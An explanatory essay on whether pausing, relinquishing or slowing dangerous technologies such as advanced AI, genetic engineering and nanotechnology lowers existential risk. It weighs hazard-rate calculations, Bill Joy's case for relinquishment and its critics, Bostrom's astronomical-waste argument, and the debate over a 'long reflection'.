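# Halting Dangerous Technology: Does Deliberate Stagnation Lower Existential Risk?

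## The risk of standing still and the risk of moving on

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends the human species or ruins its future beyond recovery. For most of history, only natural events could have caused one, such as a large asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption big enough to darken the sky for years. Since 1945, people have also been able to build things that might cause one. Many people who study the subject now expect most of the danger to come from human technologies, including new and future ones such as engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence.

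Leaving a dangerous technology undeveloped, whether temporarily or permanently, may not make humanity safer. A halt avoids any danger from developing the technology, but other dangers remain in the meantime, and the technology might have helped defend against some of them. Weighing the risk of moving on against the risk of standing still therefore requires a common measure.

Extinction is the simplest kind of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), adds two more: a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never rebuild, and a dystopia that nobody can ever escape. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord described the first as a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging forever, and the second as "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. The harm must be permanent, so a war that killed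 most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, even over a thousand years. This wider definition complicates the case for halting technology, because a permanent halt might itself foreclose most of what humanity could have become.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given survival so far. The proviso is there because a species can die only once, so the hazard of the year 2090 threatens only a humanity that has made it to 2090. Adding up the hazard rates over a stretch of years gives the cumulative risk, and the chance S of surviving the whole stretch is

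S = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h_T the rate in the last, and exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI development, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year, which adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the later months endanger only the worlds that survived the earlier ones. Conversely, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.386. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. It is a convenient measure because very different kinds of danger can be added together once they are converted to it.

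Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, by this formula, humanity can survive over an unlimited future only if the cumulative risk stays finite. This roughly means that the hazard rate must keep falling toward zero. At any constant hazard rate, however small, a catastrophe is certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. At a constant risk of one in a million per year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 690,000 years.

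### State risk and transition risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a given condition and grows with the time spent there, while a transition risk comes from moving into a new condition. Bostrom called the second kind "step risk"; Ord calls it "transition risk" when he takes up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. The distinction seems to be Bostrom's, though according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013.

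Asteroids are the clearest state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* observes that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could arrive. No particular moment is especially dangerous, so the total risk depends on how long humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids.

An example of a transition risk is a machine so powerful that, when first switched on, it will either work as its builders intended or kill everyone within a week. The danger lies in switching it on, so if the builders wait ten years and then do the same thing with the same knowledge, they run the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides on their model, give two less stylized examples: work at a frontier virology laboratory, and the building of an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate.

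Nuclear weapons have posed both a transition risk and a state risk. Before the first test, on July 16, 1945, scientists openly speculated that the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. The Irish Times recounts that James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the fireball rise and thought for an instant that this had happened. That transition risk was over almost at once. The arsenals that followed created a state risk that continues today, because every year they exist carries some chance of an all-out war.

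The 1945 test also shows that a transition risk can come from incomplete knowledge. The atmosphere was never going to ignite, but the scientists did not know this for certain, and a delay could have reduced the risk only by giving them longer to check their calculations. In other cases, engineers might use the time to build a safer design. In both cases, a delay lowers the risk only through the work done during it.

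A state risk gives humanity a reason to leave the state soon, because each further year adds to the total risk. A transition risk gives no general reason either to hurry or to delay. The danger depends on humanity's condition when it makes the transition, so the sensible course is to go ahead when waiting has made the step as safe as it is going to get. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 report, identifies two things that could make waiting for superintelligent AI increase the danger: a war, and a "hardware overhang", meaning a stock of spare computing power that a new system could use all at once.

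Some dangerous states have, or might have, a safe exit. Governments could in principle end the risk from nuclear weapons by dismantling them, which would require no new technology. The choice is harder when leaving a dangerous state requires a dangerous transition, because the advice to hurry and the advice to take care then apply to the same decision.

The distinction between state risks and transition risks does not match the one between natural and man-made risks. Nuclear war is man-made but is a state risk, and so is the danger from engineered pathogens once the ability to make them is widespread. The EA Forum's entry comes close to equating the two distinctions. It concludes too quickly that most existential risk must come from transitions, on the grounds that natural risks are typically state risks, man-made risks are plausibly transition risks, and man-made risks are much larger.

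A transition may also leave humanity in a new state with its own hazard. A post on the same forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, gives the example of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. If governments relied on it while continuing to emit greenhouse gases, any interruption could cause temperatures to rise sharply, and an interruption would become more likely the longer they relied on it. The post raises a similar doubt about superintelligent AI, which many writers treat as a single transition after which humanity would be safe.

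### A worked example

Suppose the first use of some technology carries a one-time 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that if humanity survives, all later risk ends. No real technology is this simple, but the calculation is still useful.

Going ahead today gives a 90% chance of surviving for good. Standing still for T years at a constant background hazard h, the hazard rate humanity faces without the technology, gives a survival chance of exp(−hT). The two are equal when hT = −ln 0.9, which is about 0.105. So the break-even time is

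T = 0.105 / h

At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, standing still becomes more dangerous than moving on after about 105 years. This is slightly longer than the 100 years you get by dividing 10% by 0.1%, because of the same effect that turned Gan's 12% into 11%. At a background hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, this happens after about 92,000 years.

The 0.1% is illustrative. The other figure is an upper limit on the hazard from nature alone, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, so if natural hazards were the only ones, the break-even point would be later still. The two answers differ by a factor of 870 even though the technology is the same in both cases, which is why so much of the dispute over halting technology is about how dangerous the world is without it.

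The 105-year figure compares taking the step now with not taking it at all during that time, and is not a recommended wait. Someone who waited 105 years and then took the step at an unchanged 10% risk would have run both risks, about 19% in total. If humanity is going to take the step anyway, waiting does not make it safer, and there is any background hazard, then it is best to take the step today.

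They also mark the longest pause that could ever be worth having in this example. For a pause of T years to lower the total risk, the transition risk p at the end of it must satisfy

(1 − p) × exp(−hT) > 0.9

For a pause of 105 years, the left side just reaches 0.9 when p is zero, so even a perfectly safe transition would only offset the risk of waiting. After a shorter pause, the transition could carry some risk and still offset the risk of waiting.

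| Length of pause | Risk run while waiting, at 0.1% a year | Transition risk must fall from 10% to below, at 0.1% a year | Transition risk must fall from 10% to below, at 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.999% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 5.4% | 9.995% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.99% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | no fall is enough | 9.9% |

For waiting to reduce overall risk at the higher hazard, each year must lower the transition risk by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which a research program could conceivably fail to achieve. At the lower hazard, almost any progress would be enough.

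*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same comparison for superintelligent AI. It estimates that a year of AI safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while the yearly risk from all natural causes is about 0.0001%. On those numbers, the benefit of a year's delay is ten thousand times the natural risk incurred during it. But the first number is a guess, which the report calls very uncertain, and natural causes are not the only danger during a delay. According to the report, the largest danger apart from AI is the arrival of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Halting one technology does not stop the others, so the background hazard should include their transition risks too.

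The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a successful transition ends all later risk, so people who agree about the 10% can still disagree completely about whether to take it. If the transition only halves the background hazard, from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, the yearly gain is half as large and the break-even time doubles to about 211 years. If the new state is no safer than the old one, the gain in survival never makes up for the 10% risk, however long the horizon, and any case for the transition has to rest on other benefits.

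### Pause, relinquishment, slowdown and stagnation

A halt is any deliberate stop to developing a technology, however long it is meant to last. Writers often use related terms loosely, but an argument that is sound for one policy may fail for another.

A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when certain conditions hold. It postpones the transition, and whether it lowers the total risk depends on a calculation like the one in the table. Bostrom (2026) treats a pause and a permanent halt as separate proposals, and finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to move quickly until AI is capable enough and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

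Relinquishment is a halt that its supporters intend to be permanent. If it holds, it eliminates the transition risk, but it also removes whatever protection the technology would have brought and leaves the background hazard in place indefinitely. That hazard can still change, because research elsewhere continues and might produce better vaccines, a way to deflect asteroids, or a new danger. Someone who supports relinquishment and hopes for a long future has to believe that the hazard can be reduced in another way.

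In a slowdown, development continues at a lower speed, so it is not strictly a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to slow AI research enough to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In Gan's model, transition risk accrues with each gain in capability, as developers train models whose properties nobody yet knows, while state risk accrues with every month in which existing models are in use. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which by itself leaves the transition risk unchanged and adds to the state risk. A pause stops transition risk from accruing while it lasts, but state risk continues to accrue because the existing models are still running. In both cases, the extra time lowers the total risk only if safety research uses it to produce enough protection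 for later models, and nobody has measured how productive such research is.

Stagnation is a lasting end to technological progress in general, whether a civilization chooses it or drifts into it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation fixes the level of technology forever, and with it a hazard rate above zero, so catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to a growing literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that stagnation cannot be perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists.

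As it stands, this is not an argument against halting a particular technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result concerns the speed of technology as a whole, not what happens when people bring forward some technologies and not others. Banning one kind of virology experiment, for example, is not stagnation. But the closer a technology comes to being a general source of progress, as some people expect of advanced AI, the more giving it up would resemble stagnation, and the more of the objection would apply. Likewise, a good case for pausing one technology for twenty years does not justify stopping technology as a whole.

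How much a halt can reduce risk depends on how dangerous the transition would be today and how quickly it can be made safer. The halt also prolongs exposure to the background hazard, which adds more risk the greater that hazard is and the longer the halt lasts. The benefit of a successful transition depends on how much hazard remains afterward and on the time horizon. At 0.1% a year, standing still for 80 years carries a risk of about 7.7%, which is less than the 10% in the example, but over two centuries the risk is about 18%. The probability that the halt goes as planned also matters, since a halt that collapses early loses much of its intended safety benefit, and one that never ends prevents the transition altogether.

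## The case for giving up dangerous technologies for good

Someone who prefers relinquishment to a pause for safety reasons must believe that humanity would be in more danger with the technology than without it, even after long preparation. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known argument for this view in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy (2000) proposed giving up the most dangerous parts of three fields: genetic engineering, robotics (including machines as intelligent as people), and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. He also expected all three fields to bring great benefits, possibly including cures for most diseases.

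His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could copy themselves, so a single release could spread out of control.
2. Making them will take knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that once required a state.
4. Nobody can count on a defense, and building one could be as dangerous as the technology itself.
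5. Humanity should therefore choose not to pursue some of this knowledge.

A simple formula, which is not Joy's, shows how these steps fit together. If N people are able to cause an existential catastrophe, each has a yearly chance q of trying to, and defenses stop a share d of the attempts, the hazard rate from this source is about

h = N × q × (1 − d)

Suppose that 100,000 people have the ability to cause a catastrophe, that each has a one in ten million chance per year of using it, and that there are no defenses. The risk is then 1% a year, or about 63% over a century. Defenses that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the century's risk to about 1%. Joy expects the number of people with the ability to grow as knowledge spreads, and defenses to remain weak, so the remaining way to reduce the risk is to keep that number close to zero.

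This is mainly a state risk, and it would begin only once the knowledge existed. Waiting fifty years would not lower it, because the knowledge would be just as easy to copy afterward. Joy's argument, if sound, therefore supports relinquishment, not just a pause. But he says these powers would trouble him much less if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years, which suggests that a much wiser species could lift the ban.

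### Whether one release could destroy everyone

An organism or machine that copies itself can keep doing damage without further help, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes once. Joy's example from genetics is a plague engineered and released on purpose, as a grieving molecular biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. For nanotechnology, he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario known as "gray goo". For robotics, he expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot and, soon afterward, a species of them.

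Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, reply that nothing replicates without a suitable environment. They give the example of a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums and overran parts of the sea floor off France and California, where nothing ate it. Even so, it threatens no human life. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs to spread. Artificial replicators would be even more fragile, at least at first, because they would work only in carefully controlled conditions. People can also change the environment to hinder a replicator, as they did with hand washing and sanitary codes against infectious disease.

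This is a good answer to the fear that gray goo might escape from an early laboratory. It is weaker against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can pick a pathogen that already thrives in human beings, and its victims still die even if the pathogen then dies out for lack of hosts. But Brown and Duguid are right that terrible damage is still very far from the end of humanity, since survivors might rebuild, and Joy gives little argument that one would lead to the other.

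The two men were much less convincing about machines. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI systems now converse fluently and write software, so these points can no longer support a reply to Joy. Joy's forecasts were uneven too. He thought the breakthrough to general-purpose molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen in that time.

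### Whether society would hold the danger in check

Building a nuclear weapon required scarce raw materials and secret information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy feared that the new technologies would need neither scarce materials nor large programs, making possible what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so the knowledge would spread through ordinary commerce, where anyone could copy it and nobody could take it back.

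Brown and Duguid object that Joy leaves society out of his account. In 1974, nuclear energy experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. In their first, shorter reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) credited protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and arms treaties with greatly slowing nuclear technology. Genetically modified food ran into similar trouble. Licensing a modified corn called StarLink earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with the crops it contaminated was costing hundreds of millions.

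These are examples of companies losing customers or permission to operate, but someone who knows how to make a plague and wants to make one needs neither customers nor permission. A more relevant point is that laboratories depend on and watch one another, which makes secret work harder and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. The reactor example also supports Joy's case in one respect, because it shows that public opposition can bring a powerful and profitable technology close to a standstill.

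These points suggest that something less drastic than relinquishment might be enough, not that relinquishment would be undesirable or unworkable. But Brown and Duguid also argue that it is undesirable, because exaggerated fears do harm of their own. By their account, Thomas Malthus's calculations implied that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew about sixfold, but his reasoning had helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain. They worried that fear of new technologies could make civil liberties look like a luxury.

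### Whether defenses could work

If defenses were good enough, widespread knowledge would matter much less. Joy doubted that they would be. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was privy to discussions about the missile shield that the Reagan administration proposed in the 1980s. Clarke thought that even a very expensive local system would let a few percent of missiles through. If the threat could copy itself, letting through even that fraction could be fatal. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He also rejected the idea of escaping into space, because most people would be left behind and the dangers might follow those who left.

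Joy then asserts that the same difficulties apply to genetics and robotics, but he does not show it. Many defenses against a pathogen, such as masks, air filters and systems for detecting outbreaks, do not replicate and could not attack the people they protect.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, offered evidence that defenses can keep up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) pointed to computer viruses, which also copy themselves and which some people had expected to destroy computer networks. By his estimate, antivirus measures had kept the damage to much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He accepted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because it makes people more willing to release them and society fairly relaxed about responding. He expected society to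 work far harder against something lethal.

Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is less reassuring than he suggests, because programmers learned to stop them by failing many times and repairing the damage. Users can wipe an infected computer and restore its files, but nobody can restore a dead population. Existential risk also depends on the worst case, which is hard to infer from the average loss, however small.

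A related objection is that a ban would weaken humanity's defenses. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that open societies can protect themselves only by having the most advanced knowledge, because less scrupulous developers will continue anyway. (The institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limitations, including aging.) This version of the objection assumes that some developers would evade the ban. But even a ban that everyone obeyed would weaken humanity's defenses, because biotechnology also produces protection against natural pandemics, which are part of the background hazard.

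### What a broad ban would cost

Kurzweil asked whether anyone was willing to tell millions of people with cancer that research on bioengineered treatments would stop because someone might one day misuse it. Max More listed other losses, including implants that restore hearing and sight and treatments for aging. He called aging the "serial extinction of humanity". These objections concern only whether a ban is desirable, so they would hold even if every government could easily enforce one.

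The strength of these arguments depends on how much Joy wanted to ban, and he never drew up a list. Kurzweil thought their real disagreement was over "granularity", meaning how broad or narrow a ban should be. He favored a narrow ban on devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He doubted that anyone could cut out a whole field such as nanotechnology, because many separate projects contribute to it and because medicine depends on progress in all the other sciences. He drew the point about medicine from a quotation by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had concluded that modern technology had to go altogether. Joy's essay also starts from a passage by Kaczynski, and both men took pains to condemn him. If Kaczynski was right that the good and bad parts of technology cannot be separated, then relinquishment on Joy's terms would mean giving up far more than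 Joy supposed, and it might come close to stagnation.

Joy and More disagreed about how much the benefits were worth, and better estimates of risk would not settle that disagreement. Joy thought that people's material needs had a limit, and that near immortality was not worth a greater risk of extinction. For More, mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and he would not have called relinquishment the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's chances.

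### Precedents and enforcement

Joy's main precedent is the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. Joy says the government reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never created them. Treaties against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993. The American reasoning fits Joy's argument closely, whether or not those bans held.

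Joy's example of failure is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency, which the United Nations never adopted. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that humanity must give up a technology before a race for it begins.

The biological weapons treaty left ordinary microbiology alone, however, and Joy wanted to restrict fields with large commercial markets. He admitted that it is harder to verify a ban when forbidden work looks like permitted work. He proposed:

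- inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories;
- new protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their work to inspectors;
- a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, similar to the Hippocratic oath, with a duty to report violations even at high personal cost.

He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. The model was also weak, because the 1972 treaty had no inspection system when he wrote.

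More put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero. He argued that six billion people, many of whom needed what these technologies offered, would not agree to one, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though those were relatively easy to detect. Kurzweil added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for any company or country in a competitive world. Taken alone, these objections concern only feasibility and leave open whether a ban would be good if people could agree on it.

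But both men also argued that a failed ban would be worse than none. According to Kurzweil, it would drive research underground, where terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Joy's own premise that a few people with the right knowledge can do the work without special materials or facilities weakens his case, because inspectors would struggle to find them.

His best defense is the distinction between using knowledge and discovering it. A small group may be able to follow a published recipe that took thousands of scientists decades to develop. If the discoveries require a large and open research community, a ban could prevent them, even though it could not stop a determined group from exploiting them afterward. Kurzweil's claim that underground development would continue "unimpeded" is therefore strongest for technologies that already largely exist. For those still far from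 completion, a ban could work for a long time, as long as the missing discoveries do not also come from permitted research.

### Ignorance as a reason for restraint

Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, thought nobody was in a position to choose which technologies to give up. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he recalled that engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and that the American military started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save money on computers for its contractors. Both turned out to matter because they let people share information. He wrote that even in hindsight, people cannot tell whether cars have been good for society on balance.

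This objection to the desirability of relinquishment applies equally to going ahead, since nobody can foresee those consequences either. Dertouzos advised continuing and being ready to stop when danger was imminent. That would work for dangers that come with some warning, but Joy feared that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) also rejected relinquishment but called Dertouzos's doubts about the dangers shortsighted.

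The philosopher Hans Jonas had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance almost thirty years earlier. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observed that traditional ethics dealt with the near effects of actions because people could not do lasting damage to nature as a whole. Technology had since given them that power, and their power to act had outgrown their ability to predict. He argued that ignorance of the ultimate consequences therefore "becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". He proposed a new imperative, addressed more to public policy than to private conduct: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

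In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas proposed a rule for decisions under uncertainty, the "prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis". Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that the rule is needed because the stakes are enormous and predictions are poor. People feel little natural fear for distant generations, so Jonas thought they had a duty to imagine the disasters that might befall those generations and to let themselves be moved. He based the rule on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

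Jonas's axiom forbids certain gambles whatever the odds or the prize. Joy reports that before the first atomic test, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Taken literally, the axiom would have ruled the test out. Jonas did not claim to have proved the axiom. He conceded that a person can sacrifice the future to the present without contradiction, and he thought the duty to keep humanity going could have only a metaphysical foundation.

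A more serious difficulty is that a halt also puts humanity at stake if there is any background hazard. An axiom against every such gamble would then forbid both developing a protective technology and doing without it. Jonas wrote of the hazards of "action", and one could read him as treating harm from acting as worse than harm from failing to act. A supporter of relinquishment would have to defend that difference. More made a similar complaint about Joy's reasoning, which he compared to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued for belief in God because it requires little sacrifice and may avert an infinite loss. More agreed that relinquishment would be rational if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he denied that it would do either.

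*A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* (2025) reads Jonas more mildly, as giving pessimistic predictions more weight than optimistic ones, but not enough to override everything else. This avoids the contradiction, but the rule then no longer leads automatically to relinquishment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to advanced AI. Under this principle, for which scholars commonly credit Jonas with the theoretical groundwork, states must act against threats of serious or irreversible damage without waiting for scientific certainty. The paper argues that the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to trigger the principle, and that states therefore have an international obligation to regulate AI. Justifying a permanent ban would also require showing that no later discovery could make the technology safe enough.

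### Saying "enough"

The environmental writer Bill McKibben gives a reason for relinquishment that would apply even if people kept control of the technology. In *Enough* (2003), he warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could carry people past a point of no return, beyond which human life might lose its meaning. According to Leonardo Digital Reviews, he accepts gene therapies that affect only the patient but objects to germline engineering, which alters the genes that descendants inherit, and to the potential of robotics and nanotechnology to destroy the world. He regards the claim that such innovation is inevitable as a ruse to prevent discussion.

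Reliable defenses would answer most of Joy's worry, but not McKibben's worry about germline engineering. McKibben would object to redesigning children even if the procedure never failed, so safety research would give him no reason to end the halt. His argument bears on existential risk only if the change he fears would ruin humanity's future, and people disagree about that. Max More, for example, hoped for much the same change and saw it as progress beyond humanity's inherited limits.

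McKibben also argues that these technologies would reduce freedom. *Enough Already*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes him as calling them "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", because they would take liberty first from parents and then from every later generation. But a permanent ban would also limit every later generation's choices. If the aim is to preserve people's ability to choose, his argument supports a halt that later generations could lift.

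## The case for waiting until the transition is safer

Many people who want to halt a dangerous technology expect humanity to need it eventually, or at least to gain enormously from it. They want to delay it until people have learned how to introduce it safely. Unlike Joy, they worry mainly about a transition risk, which work during the delay might reduce. They therefore have to explain why the benefits can be postponed and when the halt should end.

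### How little a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with good lives. Each year before such a civilization spreads into space therefore reduces the number of people who will ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than the Earth does now, there would be 10²³ people at a time. At one lifetime per century, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the people were simulated on computers instead, Bostrom's estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

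Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as much well-being as possible should care far more about safety than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

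One way to reconstruct this figure is to suppose that humanity has a chance S of reaching a great future, which would last until a fixed date L years from now, with every year equally valuable. A delay of D years that raises the chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(S + 0.01) × (L − D) > S × L

or, rearranged,

D < 0.01 × L / (S + 0.01)

The acceptable delay is always at least 1% of L, because S + 0.01 cannot exceed 1. For a future of a billion years, that is at least 10 million years. If humanity's chance started at 50%, the acceptable delay would be nearly 20 million years.

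Ord considered a different loss from delay: the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries beyond humanity's reach every year. *The Precipice* puts this yearly loss at only "about one part in five billion" of what humanity could reach. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 50 million years.

Both figures are exchange rates between time and risk, not recommended waits, because they leave out the danger that accumulates while humanity waits. That danger is much greater than the loss from delay itself. Even a background hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper limit on the hazard from nature alone, is about 5,700 times Ord's yearly loss. At that rate, waiting lowers the chance of survival by a percentage point in about 8,700 years. At 0.1% a year, it does so in only ten years. So if Bostrom and Ord are right, the lost stars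 hardly matter to the timing of a dangerous technology, and the background hazard is the main reason not to wait too long.

### What the delay argument assumes

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a contribution to a 2023 debate about pausing AI, identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion: that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one, that replacing everyone now alive with a new population would be no loss in itself, that a civilization that spreads into space after a long delay would be as valuable as one that spreads soon, and that future goods count as much as present ones. According to the essay, none of the four is overwhelmingly compelling, and the argument that combines them is weaker still.

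Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. If the first is false, and value levels off as a civilization grows, then losing a few galaxies is an even smaller loss, and delay becomes less bad compared with extinction. Discounting, however, greatly weakens the case for delay. If goods lose 1% of their value for each year they are in the future, a year's delay loses about 1% of all future value, and lowering the risk by a percentage point justifies only a year or two of delay. Bostrom thought the argument could withstand some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years holds only if the rate is no more than around one part in a billion a year.

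The third assumption is doubtful for very long delays. Over a million years, culture and biology could change so much that the civilization that finally spread would have little of what people value today. This is a minor worry for a delay of thirty years.

Bostrom himself has qualified the second assumption. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the risk of catastrophe has to be weighed against their risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that this often favors moving soon.

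The argument also depends on humanity lasting a very long time after the transition. If a hazard of 0.1% a year remained, the future would last only about 1,000 years on average, and a percentage point of risk would be worth about ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. As Riley Harris's *Summary* of his paper explains, Thorstad finds that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower. This is because there is less to gain from surviving one danger if another is likely to follow soon. People who think the world is very dangerous, and will stay so, therefore cannot simply use Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

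### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to another danger, that humanity might survive, spread across the galaxies, and do the wrong thing with them. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he pointed out that Aristotle thought seriously about ethics all his life and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad without knowing it. He therefore proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off irreversible decisions and spend perhaps 10,000 years, or even a million, working out what is valuable. Compared with the billions of years that might follow, he said, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

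Ord estimates that humanity would lose about 0.0002% of what it could reach by reflecting for 10,000 years, and about 0.02% by reflecting for a million. If better values would improve the future by even 1%, either delay would be worthwhile. But at a background hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, the shorter reflection would carry a 1.1% risk of catastrophe and the longer one a 68% risk. This is why MacAskill and Ord both think humanity first has to reach what Ord calls "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity would then reflect, and afterward act on its conclusions.

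Because of this order, the long reflection gives less support to halting technology than people sometimes suppose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts it among the arguments for delaying advanced AI. Yet MacAskill expects people in the long reflection to have far more powerful technology than today's, including AI systems that would supply moral arguments for humans to judge. In his version, most of the dangerous transitions would already be over. People would put off settling space and other irreversible steps, which for Ord include redesigning human biology.

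The economist Robin Hanson thinks even this much restraint would be a disaster. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that could be undone only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hopes to reach existential security with the bare minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson argues that a long reflection would require a true world government.

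Hanson also objects that the reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so. That outcome might count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's own definition, since humanity would never fulfill its potential.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a reply on an effective altruism forum, traces the dispute to values. Hanson has no strong wish to steer the distant future toward what people value now, so he sees little benefit to outweigh the drawbacks. That may explain why he finds the idea so unattractive, but it does not make the control needed for a long reflection any less intrusive, or the reflection any more likely to end.

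A better reply is to propose a shorter period of restraint. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected. It suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than people could in those 1,000. A few years of restraint would need much less coercion and give people less time to become attached to it. But humanity must first build AI capable of such work.

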